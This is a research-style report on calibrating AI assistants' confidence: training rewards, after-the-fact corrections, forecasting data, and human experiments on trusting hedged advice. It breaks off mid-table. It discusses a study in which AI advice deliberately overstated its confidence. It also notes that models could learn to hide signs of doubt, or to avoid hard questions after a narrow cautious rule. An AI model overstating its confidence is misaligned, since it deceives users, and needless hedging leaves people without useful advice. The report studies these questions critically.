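Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs of text. From each question's text, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to notice when it lacked information. They then tested it on six sets of questions it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

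| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers on both the familiar and the unseen tasks, as expected from a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. On the unseen tasks, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 50% of the time, the same as chance, compared with 68% after RLCR.

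RLCR therefore improved both reliability and resolution, whereas Leng and colleagues' repairs improved only reliability in most of their tests. But an average gap of 21 percentage points on unseen tasks is still large. A second version of the model, trained on mathematics, had an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from its reward, and prompting a model to reason about its uncertainty was a poor substitute for that training. Such a prompt reduced the calibration error of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards only from 0.37 to 0.34 on the original task. When the RLCR model was told to skip that reasoning, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.34.

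Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent. They had it answer the same question many times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on the original task but often went higher on unseen tasks. The officials in Friedman's survey made a similar mistake when their probabilities for two opposite statements added up to 110%.

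*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a different proper scoring rule. The model's reward is the logarithm of its confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. This rule punishes confident errors much more severely. The penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.9 points at 60% confidence and about 4.6 at 99%. It would be infinite at 100%, so the researchers cap it.

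The training prevents deliberate errors by rewarding only the model's stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the training treats that answer as fixed, so it doesn't encourage worse answers. The model's accuracy on trivia was 63.1% both before and after the training.

The model was Llama 3 8B, trained only on trivia questions. The last two columns show how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

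| Test | Calibration error before | After | Right above wrong before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same task) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 59% | 86% |
| Medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 51% | 66% |
| Common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 54% | 64% |

The result on medical questions is the most encouraging for the proposal, because the model trained on trivia and became much better calibrated in a field it had not trained on. It was right on only about half of these questions, so lower confidence was appropriate. On common-sense questions, the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the overall gap between confidence and accuracy stayed as large as before. A developer who had tested only the medical questions would have overestimated how well the training carries over to other subjects.

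Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried Leng and colleagues' two repairs on the trivia questions. The repairs left calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as with no training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have a rival method, but their result fits the general pattern that human preferences are a weaker guide to well-calibrated confidence than known answers are.

These models all have 3 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how ChatGPT or Claude would behave after the same training.

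### Correcting confidence after training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its stated confidence afterwards. The simplest method works like the relabelling of Carla's rain forecasts. The developer collects answers that someone has marked right or wrong, groups them by stated confidence, and replaces each group's stated confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

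This method improves reliability on average but can leave subjects with opposite errors, as in the earlier case of an assistant that looked perfectly calibrated overall. Multicalibration deals with this by searching for the subjects where confidence is off. The usual algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the marked answers into cells by subject and stated confidence.
2. For each cell, find the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Square the gap and multiply it by the cell's share of all answers.
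3. Take the cell with the largest result and replace its stated confidence with its accuracy.
4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are small enough.

Suppose an assistant has stated 80% confidence in 1,000 answers and was right on 80% of them overall.

| Subject | Answers | Accuracy | Squared gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 500 | 90% | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Medicine | 300 | 80% | 0 |
| Foreign policy | 200 | 55% | 0.0625 × 0.2 = 0.0125 |

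The algorithm first lowers the confidence on foreign policy to 55%, then raises the confidence on weather to 90%. Each correction reduces the Brier score by the number in the last column, so the score falls from 0.16 to 0.1425. The score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop.

The repetition matters when subjects overlap. For example, a question about how sanctions affect a country's hospitals belongs to both medicine and foreign policy. If the algorithm corrects medicine and then foreign policy, the second correction can open a gap in medicine, so the algorithm adjusts medicine again.

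Multicalibration by subject is close to the proposal but differs in two ways. It corrects the assistant's confidence based on the assistant's own record, rather than on a general view of how predictable the subject is. And it can raise confidence as well as lower it, so an assistant that was too cautious about ceasefires would become more confident.

However, subjects may not be the best way to group answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) also grouped answers by how the model had reasoned. They wrote yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether the model had expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. Another language model answered these questions for each response, and the algorithm used the resulting groups alongside the subjects.

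In one example, using computer security questions, the answers with 70–80% confidence after correction by subject seemed well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't. The published percentages imply that the example rests on fewer than 100 answers, but it shows how accuracy can vary widely within a single subject, even among answers with similar confidence.

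The researchers applied each method to Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of factual questions. Two sets, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, are exams covering many academic and professional subjects, and the other two are trivia. The table gives the Brier scores on held-out answers.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Simple, all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
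| By subject | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By subject and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The simple correction achieved 65% to 86% of the total improvement. A developer with a set of marked answers could get most of the benefit without retraining the model or sorting questions by subject.

On three of the four sets, grouping by reasoning also helped more than grouping by subject, and adding subjects to the reasoning groups made little further difference. This is evidence against setting an assistant's confidence by domain alone. Signs of doubt in the reasoning about a question often predicted the correctness of the answer better than the question's subject did. PopQA was the exception, so the subject can still provide information that the reasoning doesn't.

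Fedorova and colleagues never use these corrected scores as a reward. Doing so might train the model to keep signs of doubt out of its reasoning, and those signs would then no longer be useful.

The method's main limitation is that it needs marked answers that represent the domain where people will use it. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor built from a model's answers to trivia may perform badly when the model discusses politics. They found that corrections based on reasoning transferred fairly well between their four sets of questions, though each predictor did best on the set it came from. All four sets contain factual questions with known answers, so the result is only weak evidence that the corrections would transfer to forecasts or advice.

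Corrections added afterwards can also transfer to new tasks less well than confidence a model has learned to state itself. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is right. The two had almost the same calibration error on trivia, which both were trained on. The program's error was 0.21 on medical questions, compared with 0.11 for their method, and 0.48 on common-sense questions, compared with 0.29. Damani and colleagues found a much smaller difference. A second language model trained to judge the first one's answers had an error of 0.24 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

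### Training on events that have resolved

A model can learn from exam questions, which have known answers, and also from forecasts, once their outcomes are known. The forecasting models Foresight-32B and OpenForecaster were trained on resolved real-world events, and the forecasting company Mantic has taken the same approach.

The Brier reward needs no change for forecasting. The model receives a question such as "Will the two states sign a border agreement by 30 June?", along with information from before the event, and states a probability of "yes". Once the outcome is known, the model's reward is reduced by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome. The derivation above holds whether the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance of a settled fact or from chance.

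In one respect, forecasts are safer to train on than exam questions. The model only states a probability for an event that someone else has chosen, and it can't make the event less likely by answering badly, so a Brier score alone doesn't reward deliberate errors.

But a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%. An honest forecaster who says 10% loses 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Another who says 20% loses 0.04 or 0.64, so the worse forecaster loses less whenever the event happens. On average the honest forecaster loses 0.09 and the other 0.10, but individual results vary so much that the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 144 independent questions.

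A forecaster at one weather station can observe that many outcomes for rain within five months. Foreign policy provides far fewer, and they are seldom independent. Twenty questions about one war may all depend on whether a single offensive succeeds, and would then provide little more evidence than one question. Training can combine questions from many subjects to get enough outcomes, but the model may then learn a level of confidence that is right for the mixture as a whole but wrong for subjects with few questions.

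Developers can't easily make up the shortage with older events. A language model's training data covers much of what happened before its cutoff date, so a question about the 2011 intervention in Libya would test the model's memory. Training questions usually have to resolve after the cutoff, which limits them to horizons of months or perhaps a couple of years. To train a model on fifteen-year forecasts today, a developer would need one whose training data included nothing written after 2011.

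### From checkable tasks to advice

If foreign policy has too few outcomes to learn from, an assistant might still learn to judge its confidence by training on mathematics, trivia and short-term forecasts, then apply that skill to harder subjects. Several studies from 2026 test how well the skill transfers, with mixed results.

The most favourable results are for factual questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a correction on trivia and found that it worked nearly as well on other sets of factual questions. These sets are similar to trivia, since they also require the model to recall facts.

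Calibration learned on mathematics can partly carry over to factual questions, though the two domains are far apart. In *CALIBER* (2026), a model trained on mathematics became better calibrated on trivia and graduate-level science, but clear gaps between its confidence and its accuracy remained. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate companion to judge a model's answers in mathematics. The companion kept much of its skill on factual questions, where its lead over other methods, including those based on reinforcement learning, was larger than on mathematics. Confidence learned through rewards alone may therefore transfer less well than results on the original task suggest.

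*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program trained to read signs of future confidence from a model's internal activity. The program worked on new questions of a similar kind but gave inconsistent results when moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The paper concludes that these signs don't seem to form a universal measure of confidence.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found much the same for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Calibration transferred best between tasks that required similar kinds of thinking. But on a benchmark not used in its training, a version trained on a wide mixture of tasks gave the best calibration of the methods tested. A broad range of training tasks may therefore help more than a large number of similar ones.

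All of these studies use tasks with right or wrong answers. None tests whether an assistant that has learned to state its confidence accurately on such tasks also gives well-judged advice. The nearest evidence is the improvement on medical exam questions after training on trivia, but an exam question has one correct option, while a patient with an unprovoked blood clot has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of another clot.

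The aide's question about sanctions involves an event, an effect and a question of value. Outcomes can directly test only forecasts of the event. A model might therefore learn to give calibrated probabilities for a border agreement but still describe what sanctions would achieve with the confidence it learned from its training text.

A developer could test part of this gap now by having an assistant predict the effects measured in randomised trials of treatments and social programmes before the results are published, then scoring its confidence in each prediction. If training on trivia and short-term events also improved those scores, there would be some reason to trust the assistant's confidence about the effects of policies that nobody can randomise. The reason would be weaker for sanctions than for a school meals programme, because governments and their opponents react to each other in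 ways that most trials don't capture.

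## How people act on firm and hedged advice

Accurate confidence is useful only if people read it correctly and act on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The calibration gap is the difference in reliability between a model's confidence in its answers and its users' confidence in them. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and its users can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The discrimination gap matters more for the proposal, because stating different levels of confidence achieves little if people trust an answer about sanctions as much as one about rain regardless of the level stated.

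### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Annotators who mark down hedged answers may dislike uncertainty, or they may dislike an adviser who seems unsure. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated these possibilities in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or called one event more likely than another. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they were more likely to choose the second.

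In one exception mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". Still, an assistant can probably say "there's a 70% chance of rain" without losing people's respect, though wording the same forecast as "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" may make the assistant seem less competent.

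People don't always follow the advice they rate highly, so Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 more studies, in which they paid 17,615 people for accuracy (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, 2023). In most of the studies, people predicted a sports result, saw a statistical model's prediction and chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Some saw only the model's best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw a range followed the advice more often, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

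One possible reason is that a range shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. But the effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so a range can make poor advice more persuasive too.

### What happens after a confident error

Gaertig and Simmons also cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. Mistakes about sanctions take far longer to discover than mistakes about rain, so people are most likely to favor overconfident advisers in the kind of domain where, under the proposal, assistants should be cautious.

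In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

In the experiment, whether an answer was wrong affected trust much more than how confident it was. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Part of that difference may be because high confidence had raised the first group's trust to begin with. In interviews for the same project, one person expected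 to be "very mad" about a confident error and to stop using AI.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. People can learn from an assistant's errors only on subjects where they find out about them.

### When exaggeration helped

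Showing honest confidence might still be a mistake if people give advice too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census data. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale between two possible answers, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated.

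| Task | People alone | People after advice | The advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People changed their response only about half the time. On paintings, they gained about 12 percentage points, when copying the advice would have gained them about 26. (Small random changes to the advice in this round may have made it slightly less accurate than the last column shows.)

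Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the confidence levels that would lead to the best final answers. They kept the recommended answer the same and changed only the stated confidence, p, using this formula:

ln(shown p / (1 − shown p)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

If α and β are both 1, an honest 60% becomes 80% and an honest 90% becomes 96%. The researchers compared their exaggerated advice with honest advice on new participants, 50 for each task. The exaggerated advice improved final accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, the advantage was 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

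An AI that overstates its confidence can sometimes improve a user's decisions. Suppose a user changes an answer only if the AI is at least ten points more confident than they are. The user is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, and the AI is 75% sure that it is Romantic. If both are well calibrated, rely on independent evidence and start from even odds, the odds that it is Romantic are (75/25) × (30/70), or a 56% chance. The user should switch but doesn't, because the AI is only five points more confident. If the AI claimed to be 85% sure, the user would switch and be right more often.

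But if the AI is only 55% sure and still claims 85%, the user switches again, although Romantic is now only 34% likely. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found in their analysis that exaggerating weak advice makes the final answers worse.

Exaggeration also helped more when the advice was more accurate. In the simulations, it raised final accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time. So even if an assistant were allowed to exaggerate, these results would give little reason to do so on unpredictable subjects.

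The experiments were also limited to non-experts, and the advice was more accurate than the average participant on all four tasks. Participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to discover the exaggeration and start discounting it. The researchers' model predicted that people would be most likely to change their response when the advice was confidently wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say their methods are not suitable for practical use. Anyone who applied the cost-loss rule to exaggerated advice would also be using a false probability.

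A smaller test with 100 people raises doubts about how much users learn from differences in confidence. Adjusted for people's initial answers, accuracy on paintings rose by 19.0 points with honest confidence, 28.5 with exaggerated confidence, and 29.1 when the advice always appeared nearly certain and so gave no sign of which answers were weak. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the similarity between the last two figures could be due to chance.

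### Users who misjudge their own skill

People ignore good advice partly because they overestimate their own judgement. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and state the probability that the person in each was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's probability. The researchers told them that the AI was calibrated, more accurate than the average person and less accurate than the best.

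The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Its help raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had that help would have done better by simply following the AI. Working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points. People who wrongly believe they are among the best have an obvious reason to overrule an AI that is only "better than average".

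Low-skilled people who judged their ability accurately gained the most from the AI's help, nearly 10 points. Skilled people who misjudged their ability gained the least. More confident people benefited less when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, while less confident people did worse when it was wrong, presumably because they followed it. Exaggerating the AI's confidence might therefore help overconfident users but harm underconfident ones. Caplin and colleagues didn't randomly assign people's self-knowledge, so some other trait could explain the differences, but the result held when they accounted for scores on a reasoning test.

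*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the same tendency in an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When an AI disagreed with their first answer, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident.

Even a user with good self-knowledge can find calibrated advice hard to use. Suppose an AI gives a doctor an estimate for each patient, either 60% or 80%, of the chance that a treatment will help. The table shows how often the treatment helps, depending on the AI's estimate and the doctor's own opinion, with equal numbers of patients in each cell.

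| Doctor's opinion | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 30% | 80% |
| Confident | 90% | 80% |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that an AI's stated probabilities can be perfectly calibrated on average and still mislead users. For example, it could be right for a confident doctor to be more willing to treat a patient when the AI states 60% than when it states 80%, which no sensible doctor would guess. The paper also shows that multicalibration, here calibrating the AI separately for each level of user confidence, can prevent this problem. An assistant would need the user's level of confidence to use this method, so it might have to ask.

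### Following the label

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper presented at the AI conference AAAI, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people followed confidence labels that were barely informative. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

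People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the confidence label matched the result (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they were more likely to accept it than reject it if it was labeled high confidence, but much more likely to reject it if it was labeled low confidence. More people also abandoned right answers when the AI's wrong advice was labeled high confidence than when it was labeled low confidence.

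The comparison between Fregosi and colleagues' "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" sets of puzzles exaggerates what calibration can achieve, because even a perfectly calibrated AI can't identify in advance which of its answers will be wrong. The sets also contained different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the difference in results may come from the puzzles.

The experiment is better evidence of how readily people follow a label. The high and low labels matched the result in only 8 of 15 cases, which is close to chance. People rated the advice more useful when it came with high confidence, giving it 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 for low confidence. The ratings differed much less by whether the label matched the result, averaging 2.21 for matching labels and 2.09 for misleading ones.

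### Whether people notice the subject

In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, 79% said it was important to know when an AI is unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. But few users ask a chatbot how confident it is, which was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The researchers suggest that signs of confidence had less effect on medical questions, but their tests found no significant difference in that effect between topics. Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or mathematics answers, regardless of the confidence shown or whether the answer was right. Some suspicion was justified, since one wrong answer gave a starting dose of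 a blood pressure drug that was five times too high, but people were also suspicious of the correct dose.

Users therefore bring their own views about which subjects to distrust, and stated confidence influences them only slightly. It is still unknown whether they would notice that an assistant is more confident about rain than about sanctions. Each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare the chatbot's confidence across subjects. The experiment also measured opinions rather than decisions.

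### Numbers, phrases and reasons for doubt

A number is precise only if people know what it refers to. Some of Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and one believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. "Confidence: 70%" beneath a long answer about sanctions allows this confusion because the number isn't tied to a specific event, as it is in "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow".

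The effect of a hedge depends on small differences in wording. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. People may therefore heed the wording that makes an adviser look worse. Hedging can also put people off right answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

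Explaining the AI's uncertainty has not worked reliably either. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation. They were only slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

To test decisions directly, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no indication of uncertainty, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on uncertain words.

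| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| One score | 66% | 62% | No significant change |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% | 32% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | No significant change |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Scores for each step made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because such a detailed account of the uncertainty made checking seem unnecessary. The scores came from ordinary methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

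Of these wordings, a probability or range attached to a specific outcome has the best support, because people accept it without thinking less of the adviser. It improves decisions only if it is accurate and the user has a sensible alternative when the outcome is unlikely or the range is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which showing an AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. A reason for doubt may therefore be more useful with a next step, such as checking the forecast again on Saturday morning or asking a specialist on the neighbouring state, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

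## Should firmness follow the domain, the question or the stakes?

A developer who wants an assistant to give useful probabilities has to decide what should set them, and when the assistant should go further and recommend an action. Under the proposal, the domain settles both. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Domains differ in how predictable they are.
2. Human experts' track records measure that difference.
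3. An assistant's accuracy follows those records, so it is high where experts do well and low where they do badly.
4. An assistant should advise more firmly where it is more accurate.

If all four premises are true, an assistant should be firm about the weather and hold back on foreign policy. Each premise is partly true, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion.

### Testing the premises

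Some domains are clearly harder to predict than others. Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that politics would stay harder to predict than the weather even with much better data, because governments react to each other's moves. Carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but if a government expects a rival to close a strait, it may send warships, and the rival may then leave the strait open.

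But even a large difference between domains can be a poor guide to a single question. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. Easy questions make up 80% of its weather questions and 30% of its foreign policy questions, so it is right 88% of the time on weather and 70.5% on foreign policy. The table shows its Brier score on an equal mix of weather and foreign policy questions, depending on how it sets its confidence.

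| Confidence set by | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79% | 0.164 |
| Domain | 88% or 70.5% | 0.157 |
| Difficulty of the question | 95% or 60% | 0.134 |

Knowing the domain gives only about a quarter of the improvement that comes from knowing how hard the question is. Narrower domains, such as "rain tomorrow" or "ceasefires within a month", would probably work better, but they contain fewer past cases to learn from. If the domains are narrowed enough, the rule becomes one about questions.

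Experts' track records are an uncertain measure of how predictable a domain is, because they also depend on the experts and the questions. Friedman's officials did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, while the Canadian analysts did very well on forecasts they had chosen to make. A developer could use the first record to argue that assistants should say almost nothing about foreign policy, or the second to argue that they should speak up.

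Many kinds of advice have no track record. For forecasts about sanctions, that is a good reason for caution, since nobody can learn without feedback. But an assistant has no reason to hedge the advice to read a contract before signing it, even though that advice has no track record either.

The best support for the third premise comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted at length in the July 2026 essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They think much of the error in forecasting elections and similar events comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. If so, no AI can do much better than the best human forecasters, whose records would show roughly how accurate an assistant could ever be. The near tie between bots and professionals in Metaculus's summer contest fits this view, but it also fits the view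 that AI is still improving and will soon pull ahead.

Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the limit is based on the best forecasters, and most of the experts Tetlock studied performed well below it. An assistant may also perform below it, depending on the model and its tools.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The cost-loss rule and GRADE both allow firm advice when the forecast is poor, and some advice is sound whatever happens. Suppose a family living near a disputed border asks whether fighting will resume this month. An assistant may have little idea, but it can firmly advise them to keep their passports, medicines and some cash in one bag. This takes almost no effort and could matter a great deal if fighting resumes.

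An adviser who can't predict the outcome may also misjudge the downsides. This is a serious problem when the downsides must also be forecast, such as the economic damage from a trade war, but not for packing a bag. A better premise is that an assistant should be firm when its advice would be the same under every estimate it could reasonably hold. Greater accuracy narrows the range of those estimates, so firm advice will be more common in predictable domains, but a wide range can still support the same action.

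### A domain's record as a starting point

A domain's record is still useful when an assistant has little other evidence of its own accuracy. The assistant can start from the base rate and move towards its own estimate only as far as the record justifies:

p = b + w(q − b)

Here b is the base rate, q is the assistant's first estimate, and w is how much trust in that estimate the record justifies. The assistant states the base rate when w is 0 and its first estimate when w is 1. Suppose ceasefires follow 20% of comparable rounds of talks, but the assistant's first estimate for the current round is 90%.

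| Trust in the first estimate (w) | Calculation | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 | 83% |

The weight can come from past results. Suppose an assistant has forecast 100 possible ceasefires, of which 20 happened. It gave 10 of them a 90% chance, and 4 of those happened. It gave the other 90 a 10% chance, and 16 of those happened. Let oᵢ be 1 if ceasefire i happened and 0 if it didn't. The weight that gives the adjusted forecasts the lowest Brier score is:

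w = Σ(qᵢ − b)(oᵢ − b) / Σ(qᵢ − b)²

The numerator is 0.7 × (4 − 2) + (−0.1) × (16 − 18) = 1.6. The denominator is 10 × 0.49 + 90 × 0.01 = 5.8, so w is about 0.28. The adjustment turns the assistant's 90% forecasts into 39% and its 10% forecasts into 17%, close to the actual frequencies of 40% and 18%.

The weight can also be greater than 1. With a base rate of 50%, a weight of 1.6 turns a forecast of 75% into 90%. This sort of correction improved the Canadian analysts' forecasts, though the developer has to keep the results between 0 and 100%. A rule that only makes assistants less firm in certain domains can't make this correction.

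A new assistant has no results of its own, so its developer can start with a weight based on human forecasters' record in the domain and let the assistant's results gradually replace it. One simple method treats the human record as if it were 100 of the assistant's own forecasts. If the weight is 0.3 based on the human record and 0.7 based on the assistant's first 300 forecasts, the combined weight is (100 × 0.3 + 300 × 0.7)/400 = 0.6. The estimate of 90% then becomes 62%. The figure of 100 is a judgement, and a developer who thinks the human record is a poor guide to the assistant's should choose a smaller one.

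The formula depends heavily on a suitable base rate. Brenner recalls that in 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because of a political disagreement about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never done anything like putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and wrongly concluded that it had not done so. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same kind of error.

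A low weight makes this error more likely because it pulls every forecast towards precedent. Suppose precedent suggests a 2% chance of missiles and an analyst's first estimate from other evidence is 60%. With a weight of 0.3 on the analyst's estimate, the adjusted probability is only 19%. Even a 19% chance of nuclear missiles nearby would be ample reason to send a plane to look, so a forecast that leans too far towards precedent can still lead to the right action if the adviser considers the stakes.

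### Four rules compared

A rule based on domain is easy to apply and check. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list similar advantages of clear rules in general. People can see in advance what a rule requires and easily spot violations, and users find it harder to talk a model out of following it. But Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement, because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious or judgement is unreliable.

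They also worry that a narrow rule could teach a model a broader lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, a model trained to hold back on foreign policy might learn to avoid difficult questions on every subject. A developer could check for this by training a model on the foreign policy rule and then testing it on other subjects, such as medicine.

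Setting confidence question by question could work much better, but only if the assistant can tell which questions are hard. The internists in the diagnosis experiment barely lowered their confidence on cases they nearly always got wrong. Models trained to reason at length did this much better when they estimated lifespans, so this approach probably suits them better than it suits older models.

An assistant's record can reveal both overconfidence and excessive caution. But developers replace models within months, while some forecasts take years to resolve. By the time anyone can score an assistant's five-year forecasts, few people will still use that model, and its record will be only a rough guide to its successor's accuracy.

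The stakes determine whether a probability is high enough to justify an action, but the probability has to be estimated separately. An assistant also needs to know the downsides of each option, which the user often knows better. If it considers only the worst that could happen, it will urge caution about nearly everything, and users won't be able to tell which warnings are serious. ChatGPT Health similarly told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

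A developer can use the domain's record to set the initial weight, the details of the question and the assistant's own results to improve the forecast, and the stakes to decide what to recommend and how firmly.

### The rules applied to four requests

Suppose a man who wants to paint his fence asks whether it will rain tomorrow. A woman with symptoms of a bladder infection asks whether to take antibiotics left over from last year. An aid agency asks whether a ceasefire will begin within 30 days, and an aide in the foreign ministry asks whether sanctions will change how a neighbouring government behaves.

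| Request | By domain | By question | By the assistant's own record | By stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
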